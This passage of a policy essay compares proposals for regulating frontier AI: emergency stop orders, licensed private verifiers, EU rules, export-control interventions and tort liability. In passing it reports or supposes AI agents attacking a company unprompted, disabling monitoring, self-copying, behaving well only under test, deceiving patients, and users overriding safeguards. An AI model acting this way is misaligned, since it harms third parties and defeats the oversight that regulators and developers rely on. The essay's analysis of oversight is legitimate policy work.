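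The deadline is a further weakness. Suppose CAISI has one team, each evaluation takes 20 days, and the deadline is 30 days. If five companies submit models on the same day, the team can finish only one evaluation before the deadline, and the other four companies could release their models before their evaluations were complete. Companies would therefore have some reason to submit at busy times. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission when the deadline passes.

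OpenAI's compulsory evaluation would also have missed the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, because the company never meant to release it. Certified private assessors would review internal use from time to time, but they could not stop it either. OpenAI also wants Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that doing this before CAISI has working methods would remove the state laws before anything had replaced them.

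Anthropic proposed something stronger. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei's call for a legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Anthropic (2026), in its Advanced AI Framework, offered legislators a range of options. In the most detailed one, an agency could act in any of these cases:

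- the developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations;
- the outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's risk assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from a deployed model, even with its safeguards working.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the company corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To protect companies from an official with a grudge, Congress could forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. But the government would then depend on an evaluator hired by the developer. If the evaluator missed a danger and the paperwork was in order, the agency could not act, even if it had noticed the danger itself. Anthropic suggests that agencies could rate evaluators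 and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, which would help.

By November the company had given members of Congress a draft bill. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a much narrower power. The government could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A missing report or an unqualified evaluator would no longer be grounds for halting a model. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model.

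### What Europe leaves to the company

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes a power to withdraw models but leaves much to developers' judgment. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The provider, the company that puts the model on the European market, must evaluate it, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025. Those that sign write their own safety frameworks and set their own criteria for acceptable risk, which they must justify, but they don't need permission to release a model.

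The AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives the framework and a report on each model. It can demand more information and test the model itself. The Commission can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. So the company first decides what is adequate, and the regulator can overrule it later.

Unlike the American state laws, the Act requires developers to mitigate risk regardless of what they have promised. A developer could follow its own framework fully and still break the Act if the framework was too weak. ARI's claim that no existing law requires adequate safety practices seems to conflict with this, unless the group meant only American law. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but it can't stop a Californian company from training or using the model in the United States.

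### Permission to exist

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House, would go further than any of these plans. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her National AI Charter Act, which she released in October as a framework rather than a bill. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve a charter before it could operate, and a new federal authority would charter smaller ones. Companies would need approval again every ten years. Before releasing a high-risk system, a company would have to demonstrate the system's safety in an isolated government testing facility and get federal approval. Inspectors could order a shutdown directly.

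Jayapal's framework would require a company to show that its system is safe before proceeding, whereas the other American plans let a company proceed until somebody finds a reason to stop it. Her framework also gives elected representatives the most direct role, since Congress would vote on the largest companies. However, Congress probably would not vote on safety alone. The charter conditions also cover union recognition, board seats, bans on owning banks or search engines, and payment for copyrighted work, and every company would have supporters and opponents on each of these issues. The framework also does not define an "AI company", so it is not yet clear which businesses would need a charter.

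### The interventions of June 2026

While these proposals circulated, the Trump administration stopped two models without relying on any of them. The president had signed an executive order on 2 June setting up a voluntary scheme that let developers give federal agencies early access to a new model for up to 30 days. The order stated that it created no compulsory licensing. Officials were to use a classified benchmark to decide which models it covered, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, and the order gave no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who would share the early access.

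Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export control, to direct Anthropic to keep every foreign national from using Fable 5, a version of Mythos that the company had released to the public days earlier. It gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, identifies the instrument as an "is-informed" letter, by which the department tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. *License to Model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, says the department acted on reports that people could override Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks.

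The public then lost all access to the models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Anthropic presumably couldn't sort its users by nationality in an hour and a half, so an order about foreigners also shut out Americans. The company had little recourse, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies in court.

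OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 without being ordered to. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, the model would go first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The government approved a broad release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. This is plausible, though companies also cooperate with governments when they don't feel threatened.

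On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, defended the temporary restrictions before Congress. He said they were based on national security concerns and were a step towards objective standards for the whole government, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026). Asked whether the administration would publish rules for the industry, he replied, "I think that's going to happen." In early August the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework and declined to publish it.

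These interventions provide almost no evidence on whether the government stopped the right models. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank and harsh critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But without published criteria, outsiders can't judge the decision, and developers can't tell what would prompt another intervention.

### Four powers to stop a model

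The bills and proposals since June would replace this improvisation with a defined emergency order, a time-limited government order to suspend or restrict a model because of imminent danger. The most detailed is section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*). Another is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran (Office of Rep. Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

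| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | ARI's blueprint | Anthropic's draft bill | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Present or imminent severe harm | Near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from three named sources | AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm |
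| Who orders | Secretary of Commerce | Senior officials whose offices the statute names | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Department of Homeland Security, in consultation with Commerce and the director of national intelligence |
| Duration | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable on a fresh finding | 72 hours, unless the government asks a court for more | Not in the law firm's summary | Not in the sponsor's announcement |
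| Burden of proof | On the Secretary | On the government, which needs substantial evidence | Presumably on Commerce, as the party asking | Not in the sponsor's announcement |
| Court review | After the order, in the federal district court in Washington, then on appeal | Expedited ruling on any extension, then on appeal | Before the model stops | Not in the sponsor's announcement |

The designs differ most in what happens while the facts are unclear. Suppose an examiner reports late on a Friday that a model appears to be copying itself to outside computers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend the model that night on a preliminary determination. If the report was wrong, the model might still be suspended for up to 45 days, or less if the company won an expedited hearing. ARI's order would also take effect at once, but it would lapse on Monday night unless the government had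 gone to court. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would keep running until a judge agreed to stop it. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, but someone must bring them evidence, which in this case would be technical and probably incomplete.

The limits on duration are also looser than they look. The summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no maximum number of renewals, so the Secretary could keep a model suspended for years by making a new finding every 90 days. ARI also proposes a second way to stop a model besides the emergency order. If a developer and the government dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, development or deployment would halt until they resolve the dispute. ARI gives no time limit for this halt, so an official who couldn't satisfy a court within 72 hours might get a longer one by disputing a safeguard instead.

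The AI Kill Switch Act would also require companies to maintain the technical means to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down completely. The department could choose milder steps, such as slowing the model or limiting access. An order is of little use if the company can't carry it out, as would be the case for copies of a model that somebody has stolen or that the developer has published for anyone to download, because the company could not shut those down.

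Neither of OpenAI's incidents would clearly have justified an order under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, because both incidents fell far short of the thresholds. A Secretary might have argued that 700 agents attacking a company without instructions to do so showed that something far worse was impending, but would have had to prove it. Emergency powers with thresholds this high can't replace ordinary supervision of how companies test their models.

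### Political abuse

A government that can stop a model controls one of the most valuable products in the economy, and a president could use that power against a company he dislikes. Anthropic has reason to worry, because the Defense Department has fought the company since February 2026 and has tried to designate it a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress also imagines subtler abuses. An administration that chooses trusted partners in secret could give only one political party early access to a model before an election, or demand changes in what a model tells its users as a condition of release.

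The proposals respond to this danger by requiring written reasons and involving judges. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to state the basis for each order and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy. Anthropic's draft would not let officials decide whether to halt a model. OpenAI's proposal avoids the danger by giving the evaluator no veto, though the events of June suggest that an administration without a statutory veto may use another power instead.

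For that reason, the FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only way any federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But Kessler justified the restrictions on Anthropic by citing national security, and a later administration could avoid the limits of section 8 by saying that an export order rested on national security in general rather than on an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic's draft seems to leave less room for this, because it would bar every other agency from suspending a model. That clause benefits Anthropic, but it would also benefit any other developer in conflict with a president.

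Judges can review an order that the Secretary issues, but they can do little if the Secretary declines to act on a dangerous model because its developer is a friend. Anthropic's June framework comes closest to addressing this, by requiring the agency to hold models of equivalent capability to the same standards. The FRONTIER Act would at least create a record, because a private verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, so somebody outside the government would know if the Secretary then did nothing.

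### Capture

Regulators sometimes come to serve the industry they regulate, which economists call regulatory capture. The executive order of June 2026 shows how this can happen before a regulator exists. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) recounts that the White House had been ready to sign a nearly identical order in late May, and had invited AI executives to the ceremony, but cancelled after a night of pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Earlier drafts had given the government 90 days of access to new models. The final order allowed up to 30 days and gave companies considerable influence over which models it covered, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Sacks called the change "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their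 releases.

Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that develop frontier models, and they went directly to the president. Most of the protections in ARI's plan apply at a lower level, to the private examiners. Examiners would be paid from a fund run by the regulator, none could depend too heavily on one developer, examination teams would rotate, and the law would restrict moves between examiners and the companies they examine. These protections would not stop executives from appealing to the president. If the courts enforced them, the rules written by Congress would offer more protection, because neither a president nor a regulator friendly to developers could remove a danger from the statutory list or lower the margin of safety without new legislation.

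Industry influence over a regulator is harder to see when it comes through technical work. Khan argues that whoever defines the tests decides what counts as dangerous, regardless of the statute. OpenAI proposes that CAISI write the methods for measuring how far AI is improving itself, but in collaboration with developers and using measurements they supply. The government would also have to hire people from the same companies, since few others have the experience. Khan would let the industry contribute as long as the methods are published, independent researchers validate them and the public body decides the final text.

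Large companies may also support strict rules because their smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. Axios expected Anthropic's proposals to revive that accusation. The thresholds partly answer it. Anthropic's own framework would cover only developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual research spending, and start-ups are far below both figures. But Khan describes OpenAI's audits and evaluations as a tollbooth for growing companies entering the frontier, and that description would fit most of these plans.

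### Delay

Review before release also delays models that would have done no harm, including some that help people find and repair security flaws. GPT-5.6 reached the general public at least 12 days late. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the model is and how much of the risk the review removes. Take the invented release described earlier, with total benefits of $5 billion and a 1 in 100 chance of an accident costing $1 trillion. If the benefits arrive evenly over a year, a 30-day review costs about $410 million. The expected loss from an accident is $10 billion, so the review pays for itself if it removes at least a little over 4% of the risk. If the chance of an accident is only 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million, and the same review isn't worth its cost even if it removes all the risk.

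A regulator therefore needs to pick out the dangerous models before it has examined them. Thresholds based on computing power do this crudely. ARI would have the regulator review its threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do. OpenAI would set thresholds for when a new version of a model needs another evaluation, so that developers could release minor updates without one. Sacks said officials had agreed to apply the June order only to models that were a real step forward in cyber capability. If officials could identify those models reliably, most releases would face no delay, but the benchmark for identifying them is classified.

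## The case for licensed private verifiers

To identify dangerous models, regulators need staff who understand them, but most people with that knowledge work for AI companies. A third view is therefore that the government should set the goal and license private verifiers to judge whether each developer meets it. American bills call these verifiers independent verification organizations. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire one, and California enacted a voluntary scheme in September 2026.

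### The argument

Safety tests have to keep changing even if their goal stays the same for years. Suppose a new model learns to recognise a standard safety test and behaves well only during it. A regulator that had written the test into a rule would need new rulemaking to change it, whereas a private verifier could replace it the same week. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private verification across the country, argues that no law can keep up with the technology, so a law should set one public standard and let verifiers improve their methods.

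Verifiers could also hire people an agency can't. Daniel King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, expects them to attract former engineers from the AI companies, insurance veterans and staff from government AI safety institutes. Because fees would fund verifiers, they could offer industry salaries without waiting for Congress to approve a budget. A verifier with several clients would learn which safeguards work at each. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers who share such information directly risk breaking antitrust law, whereas an intermediary could pass it on.

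Competition among verifiers is supposed to improve the tests. If a single agency chooses a poor test for biological weapons, every developer takes it. Three verifiers would probably choose different ones, and officials could compare the results. Ball also expects competition to limit the cost and complexity of regulation, which he thinks tend to grow when one agency has a monopoly.

Licensed private verifiers also give politicians less direct control over individual models. A president who wanted to punish a developer would have to work through a private body with its own reputation to protect, though he could still pressure the officials who license it.

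### From regulatory markets to California's law

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2023. In their scheme, the government sets the objectives and licenses several private regulators in each field. Every company in the field must choose one, but it can compare them on cost and efficiency and can switch.

Ball kept the competing private bodies but made joining voluntary. A government commission would license the bodies, and each body would publish standards and audit its member developers every year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer in tort (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) over damage that users caused by misusing its models. The protection would not cover recklessness, deceit, gross negligence or a developer's own use of a model. Hugging Face could therefore still have sued OpenAI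 over the July attack, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

Ball anticipates that developers might choose the most lenient certifier. If the commission revoked that certifier's licence, every developer the certifier had approved would lose its protection from lawsuits, including those that had done nothing wrong. Careful developers would therefore have a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But the commission would also have a reason to hesitate before revoking a licence, because doing so would expose careful developers to lawsuits over somebody else's failure. Ball calls revocation blunt and intends it only for serious misconduct.

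California's SB 813 originally resembled this plan. Under the 2025 version, developers that met the standards of a private body licensed by the attorney general would have gained protection from tort claims over harmful use of their systems, according to AI policy researcher Anton Leicht's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* in The Dispatch. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill, and a legislative committee held it. In July 2026 the bill's title still referred to a new state commission, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

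The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September has neither the shield nor the commission. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating verifiers and procedures for suspending them. The agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so the industry will help write the criteria for the bodies that assess it. A verifier may accept fees at market rates from a company it assesses, provided the fees don't depend on the result.

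SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier, and it offers them little reward for doing so. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court may consider an audit, but the audit does not settle the case. The bill therefore lacks the main incentive in Ball's plan, a liability shield. Some developers may still volunteer to reassure customers.

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. CIO Dive reports that it creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. LegiList's *AB 1405*, a summary written before the bill was signed, lists restrictions on auditing a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months.

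### Three tiers of developer

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The bill returns to Hadfield and Clark's compulsory model for the biggest companies and offers developers no protection from lawsuits in exchange. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

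| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Anyone who has trained or begun training a model above 10^26 operations | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
| Added duties | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; undergo an annual compliance audit | Undergo continuing assessment of adequacy |
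| Who checks | The Commerce Department reviews incident reports | An outside auditor, who needs no licence | A licensed verifier |

King objects that the thresholds require a developer to meet both the revenue test and the spending test. A research company that spent $12 billion and sold nothing would escape both the top and middle tiers, and would not even need a safety framework. King would make either test sufficient. He also objects that officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, although better methods may let developers train equally dangerous models with less computing.

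The bill defines critical safety incidents more broadly than the state laws do, and includes loss of control even if nobody is hurt. The developer has 72 hours to report an incident once it has good reason to believe one occurred. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified, though OpenAI might have disputed this because the bill doesn't define loss of control. The report would have gone to the Commerce Department, not to Hugging Face.

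### Who decides what

The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. Within 180 days of enactment, this official would have to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing verifiers, and criteria for deciding which changes to a model or framework are major. That is a short time to set up a new office, write three sets of technical rules, and take public comment on them.

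After that, the decisions would run as follows:

1. Congress has already defined catastrophic risk and a general standard for mitigation, which is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.
2. The Under Secretary licenses verifiers. An applicant submits a plan with its tests, its methods, its staff's qualifications and its way of keeping up with the technology. The Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.
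3. The developer writes its framework, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous.
4. The developer chooses a licensed verifier and hires it.
5. The verifier judges whether the framework, the company's governance, its monitoring and its safeguards are adequate, for internal use as well as public release. It reports at least every six months, to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, and recommends corrections.
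6. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about the recommendations. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough, and the opinion goes to the Under Secretary.
7. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary decides whether to issue an emergency order.

The fifth step matters most because Congress's standard is so general that someone, usually the verifier, would have to work out what it means for a particular model. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials approve a verifier's methods in advance and can order an extra assessment at any time, but a private body selected by the developer makes the regular judgement of that developer. ARI's blueprint, by contrast, would always have the government judge adequacy.

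The verifier would have better access than the compliance auditor. A developer could restrict how the auditor reads its documents, as in Illinois, but it would have to give the verifier access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary. It could impose only security rules narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. If the developer withheld something important, the verifier would have to describe the limitation in its report.

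A verifier's finding that safeguards are inadequate carries no penalty by itself. Suppose a verifier reports that a developer's safeguards against cyberattacks are too weak and recommends three changes. The developer agrees to make one, and the verifier writes that one is not enough. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report, and the Under Secretary receives the verifier's opinion. If the developer has met its deadlines and told the truth, it can carry on without making the other two changes. Missing a deadline or misleading the Under Secretary could cost it up to $1 million a day.

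The Under Secretary could partly close this gap. The bill calls for rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory but leaves their content open. The Office of Rep. Trahan says frameworks must conform to the federal minimum requirements, so a framework that fell below them would presumably break the law. Above that minimum, a company could disagree with its verifier indefinitely unless the danger became imminent. Fathom welcomed the bill but wants Congress to give the government more tools to make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

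### Who pays the verifier

King argues that competition will reward good verifiers, since no developer wants one with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. This is probably right, but developers also have little reason to want a strict verifier, and they are its customers, even though its job is to protect the public. There are perhaps five developers in the top tier, so a verifier that lost one client might lose a third or even all of its income.

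The bill bars compliance auditors from accepting fees that depend on their findings. It leaves verifiers' payment and conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules. Those rules could ban such fees too, but a verifier that relies on one client has a reason to please it even if the fee is fixed.

Credit rating agencies have a similar problem, because the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crash for Congress, found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The fees may not explain all of this, since many people who didn't sell ratings also misjudged the housing market. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. In the early 1970s, when Moody's charged bond issuers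 and Standard & Poor's still charged investors, Moody's gave higher ratings. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

The record of financial auditing is more mixed. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, over half of it for non-audit work, and approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. But DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found that auditors who earned more from non-audit work were no less likely to warn that a struggling client might fail. They suggest that auditors feared lawsuits and damage to their reputation more than they valued the fees.

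Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would have much less to fear from lawsuits. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had deliberately ignored the danger would still be immune if the catastrophe destroyed $5 billion of property but injured no one. Without this immunity, few small firms would enter the business, because none could pay for such a disaster. But the immunity also removes one of the two pressures that seem to have kept financial auditors honest.

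The best evidence on assigning auditors comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the plants' emissions fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

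The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from assignment alone. The repeat measurements also worked because chimney smoke has a true pollution level that a second technician can measure. But two honest verifiers could disagree about whether a safety framework is adequate, and officials might not know which was right. The result is still strong evidence against letting companies choose and pay their own assessors without further checks.

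### Keeping verifiers honest

The FRONTIER Act relies chiefly on the threat of losing a licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of a verifier that strayed materially from its plan, lost its independence or used obsolete methods. Revocation would also be mandatory if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the weakness, recommended a sufficient correction and been ignored. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to put problems in writing, but a nervous verifier might list every weakness it could think of, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

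The threat of revocation deters a verifier from being lenient only if someone is likely to discover the leniency. Suppose a verifier has three clients that each pay $20 million a year. If a harsh report carries a 30% chance of losing the client, its expected cost is $6 million. If leniency is discovered, the verifier loses its licence and all $60 million. With a 1% chance of discovery each year, the expected cost of leniency is $600,000, so leniency is more profitable. The two costs are equal when the chance of discovery is 10%. Catastrophes are too rare to expose leniency that often, so officials would have to look for it themselves.

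The bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, and the wording seems broad enough to let officials send in a different verifier. If they did this often and unpredictably, they would come close to the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't require them to do it at all.

Congress could also stop developers from choosing their own verifiers, as ARI proposes for some examinations and Anthropic for high-stakes cases. Assigning verifiers would weaken the competition that King and Ball value, because verifiers could no longer win clients by being faster or cheaper. They could still compete on quality if officials scored their work and assigned more of it to the best ones.

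The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the industry. Congress would learn from the reports if a few large firms came to dominate the market, but it would still have to act to fix the problem.

Each of these protections depends on officials who understand the subject. Leicht fears that private governance would make governments less inclined to keep up with AI, even though only they have the power to intervene in an emergency. Officials need to be able to tell a good safety test from a bad one to license verifiers well, even if approving a verifier's method once takes less work than applying it to every model and expert panels could advise the Under Secretary. King accepts that the government needs technical capacity of its own and wants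 Congress to invest heavily in CAISI. An earlier draft of the bill authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, but the FRONTIER Act left this out.

### How many verifiers exist

As of December 2026, the United States has no licensed verifiers for frontier AI. Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. SB 813 takes effect only on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from Sen. McNerney's office, and the state then has another year to write its criteria. There is no reliable count of organisations that could qualify. METR and Redwood Research are obvious candidates, but assessing a whole company continuously would be a much larger job than their brief investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

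The federal market would also take time to appear. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the bill in November and a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will take over the responsible committee in January (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*), and any bill that hasn't passed by then must start again in the new Congress.

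If the same text became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due on 28 August. If the Under Secretary licensed the first verifier that day, the largest developers would have until late August 2028 to hire one, and the first regular reports might not arrive until February 2029. The bill sets no deadline for granting that first licence, and the duty to hire a verifier begins only a year after it is granted. An Under Secretary who opposed the scheme could therefore block the assessments by never licensing a verifier.

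## The case for liability and insurance

Injured people can sue developers even if no verifier has been licensed, so some legal scholars would rely mainly on the courts. A developer would choose its own safeguards and pay for the harm its models caused, with an insurer covering part of the cost.

### The argument

Suppose a developer could spend $50 million on better sandboxes and prevent accidents that would cost other people an expected $80 million. If the developer has to pay for those accidents, it will buy the sandboxes, and no official needs to know how they work. It will turn down a safeguard that costs $50 million and prevents only $20 million in harm, but society is no worse off for that.

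The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developers will act on what they know about their systems' weaknesses if they must pay for harm even when they followed best practice. He expects little loss of useful innovation, because a model whose benefits exceed its harms should earn enough to pay for the harms. This is mostly right, but developers don't collect all the benefits. If a release earns its developer $2 billion, brings everyone else $3 billion and causes $4 billion in expected harm, society gains $1 billion. But a developer that must pay for all the harm would lose $2 billion, so it won't release the model.

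Liability lets the developer decide how much risk to take but makes it more expensive to take too much. The people who bear the risk still have no say in that decision and can only claim compensation after they are harmed.

### Negligence and strict liability

Most accident cases in the United States turn on negligence. The injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care and caused the harm by breaching it. Courts usually look at the breach narrowly. Weil points out that when a driver hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether the driver needed such a large car. By the same reasoning, a court would probably consider whether an AI developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have trained the model at all. Weil thinks a developer that had taken the standard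 precautions would probably escape liability if a criminal got around them, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

A company can be found negligent even if it follows the usual practice of its industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver and its cargo was lost. Few tugboats carried one, but the court still found a breach because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. The court could make that comparison because everyone knew what a radio cost and what it did. Someone suing a frontier AI developer has to name a safeguard the company should have used and show that it would have worked, but researchers disagree about what works. For example, OpenAI has reported that agents disabled monitoring, which would make it harder for a claimant to show that closer monitoring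 would have prevented the harm.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. US law applies this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people take care. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development the same way. Training frontier models is uncommon, but a judge would also have to accept that it is dangerous despite reasonable care, and experts disagree about that.

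Treating AI as a product would help less than it seems to. Courts adopted strict product liability in the twentieth century so that injured people would not have to prove negligence. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how the rule has moved back towards negligence for design defects. A claimant must now show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which is again difficult while safeguards are unsettled.

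### Causation

Even under strict liability, a claimant must prove that the defendant's model caused the harm. Hugging Face could probably do so for the July attack. The families of people killed by an engineered disease would find this much harder. They would need to show which model the attacker had used and that its help made a difference, and the evidence might exist only in the developer's records.

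The law also generally requires the harm to have been foreseeable. *Acting with AI* (2026) explains why this requirement is hard to apply to AI agents. A user gives a vague instruction, and the agent chooses steps that the user didn't expect and the developer couldn't have predicted. Victims will go without compensation if a court requires the exact steps to have been foreseeable, but a court that requires only some kind of harm to have been foreseeable still has to divide the blame between developer and user. One answer, from Kierans and colleagues, is to apply a rule from nuclear law to AI, under which an operator remains liable for what outsiders do if its security was inadequate.

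Some causal chains are too long to support a lawsuit. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes a powerful model, prompting its rivals to rush out dangerous ones. Nobody could plausibly sue the first company for an accident at a rival.

### Harm beyond what a company can pay

Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion in harm. The expected cost to the public is $1 billion. A company that can pay at most $100 billion faces an expected cost of only $100 million, a tenth of the risk it creates. It would refuse to spend $300 million on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though the safeguard would be worth more than three times that to the public. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Strict liability doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the company liable more often without increasing the amount it can pay.

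Nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone or destroyed the courts. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation isn't feasible. He therefore proposes that courts charge developers for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it, by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation.

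He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, can't recruit enough people honestly, and manipulates patients into joining. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. The harm is limited, but neither the developer nor the drug company wanted the system to deceive anyone, and a more capable system might have hidden this tendency until it could do far more damage. The court would order payment for both the injuries and the risk of the larger disaster.

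Awarding damages for near misses works only if near misses are much more common than disasters. If 1,000 near misses occur for every $1 trillion disaster, damages of $1 billion for each would cover the full cost, and a $100 billion company could pay such an award. If only ten occur, each award would have to be $100 billion, the company's entire value.

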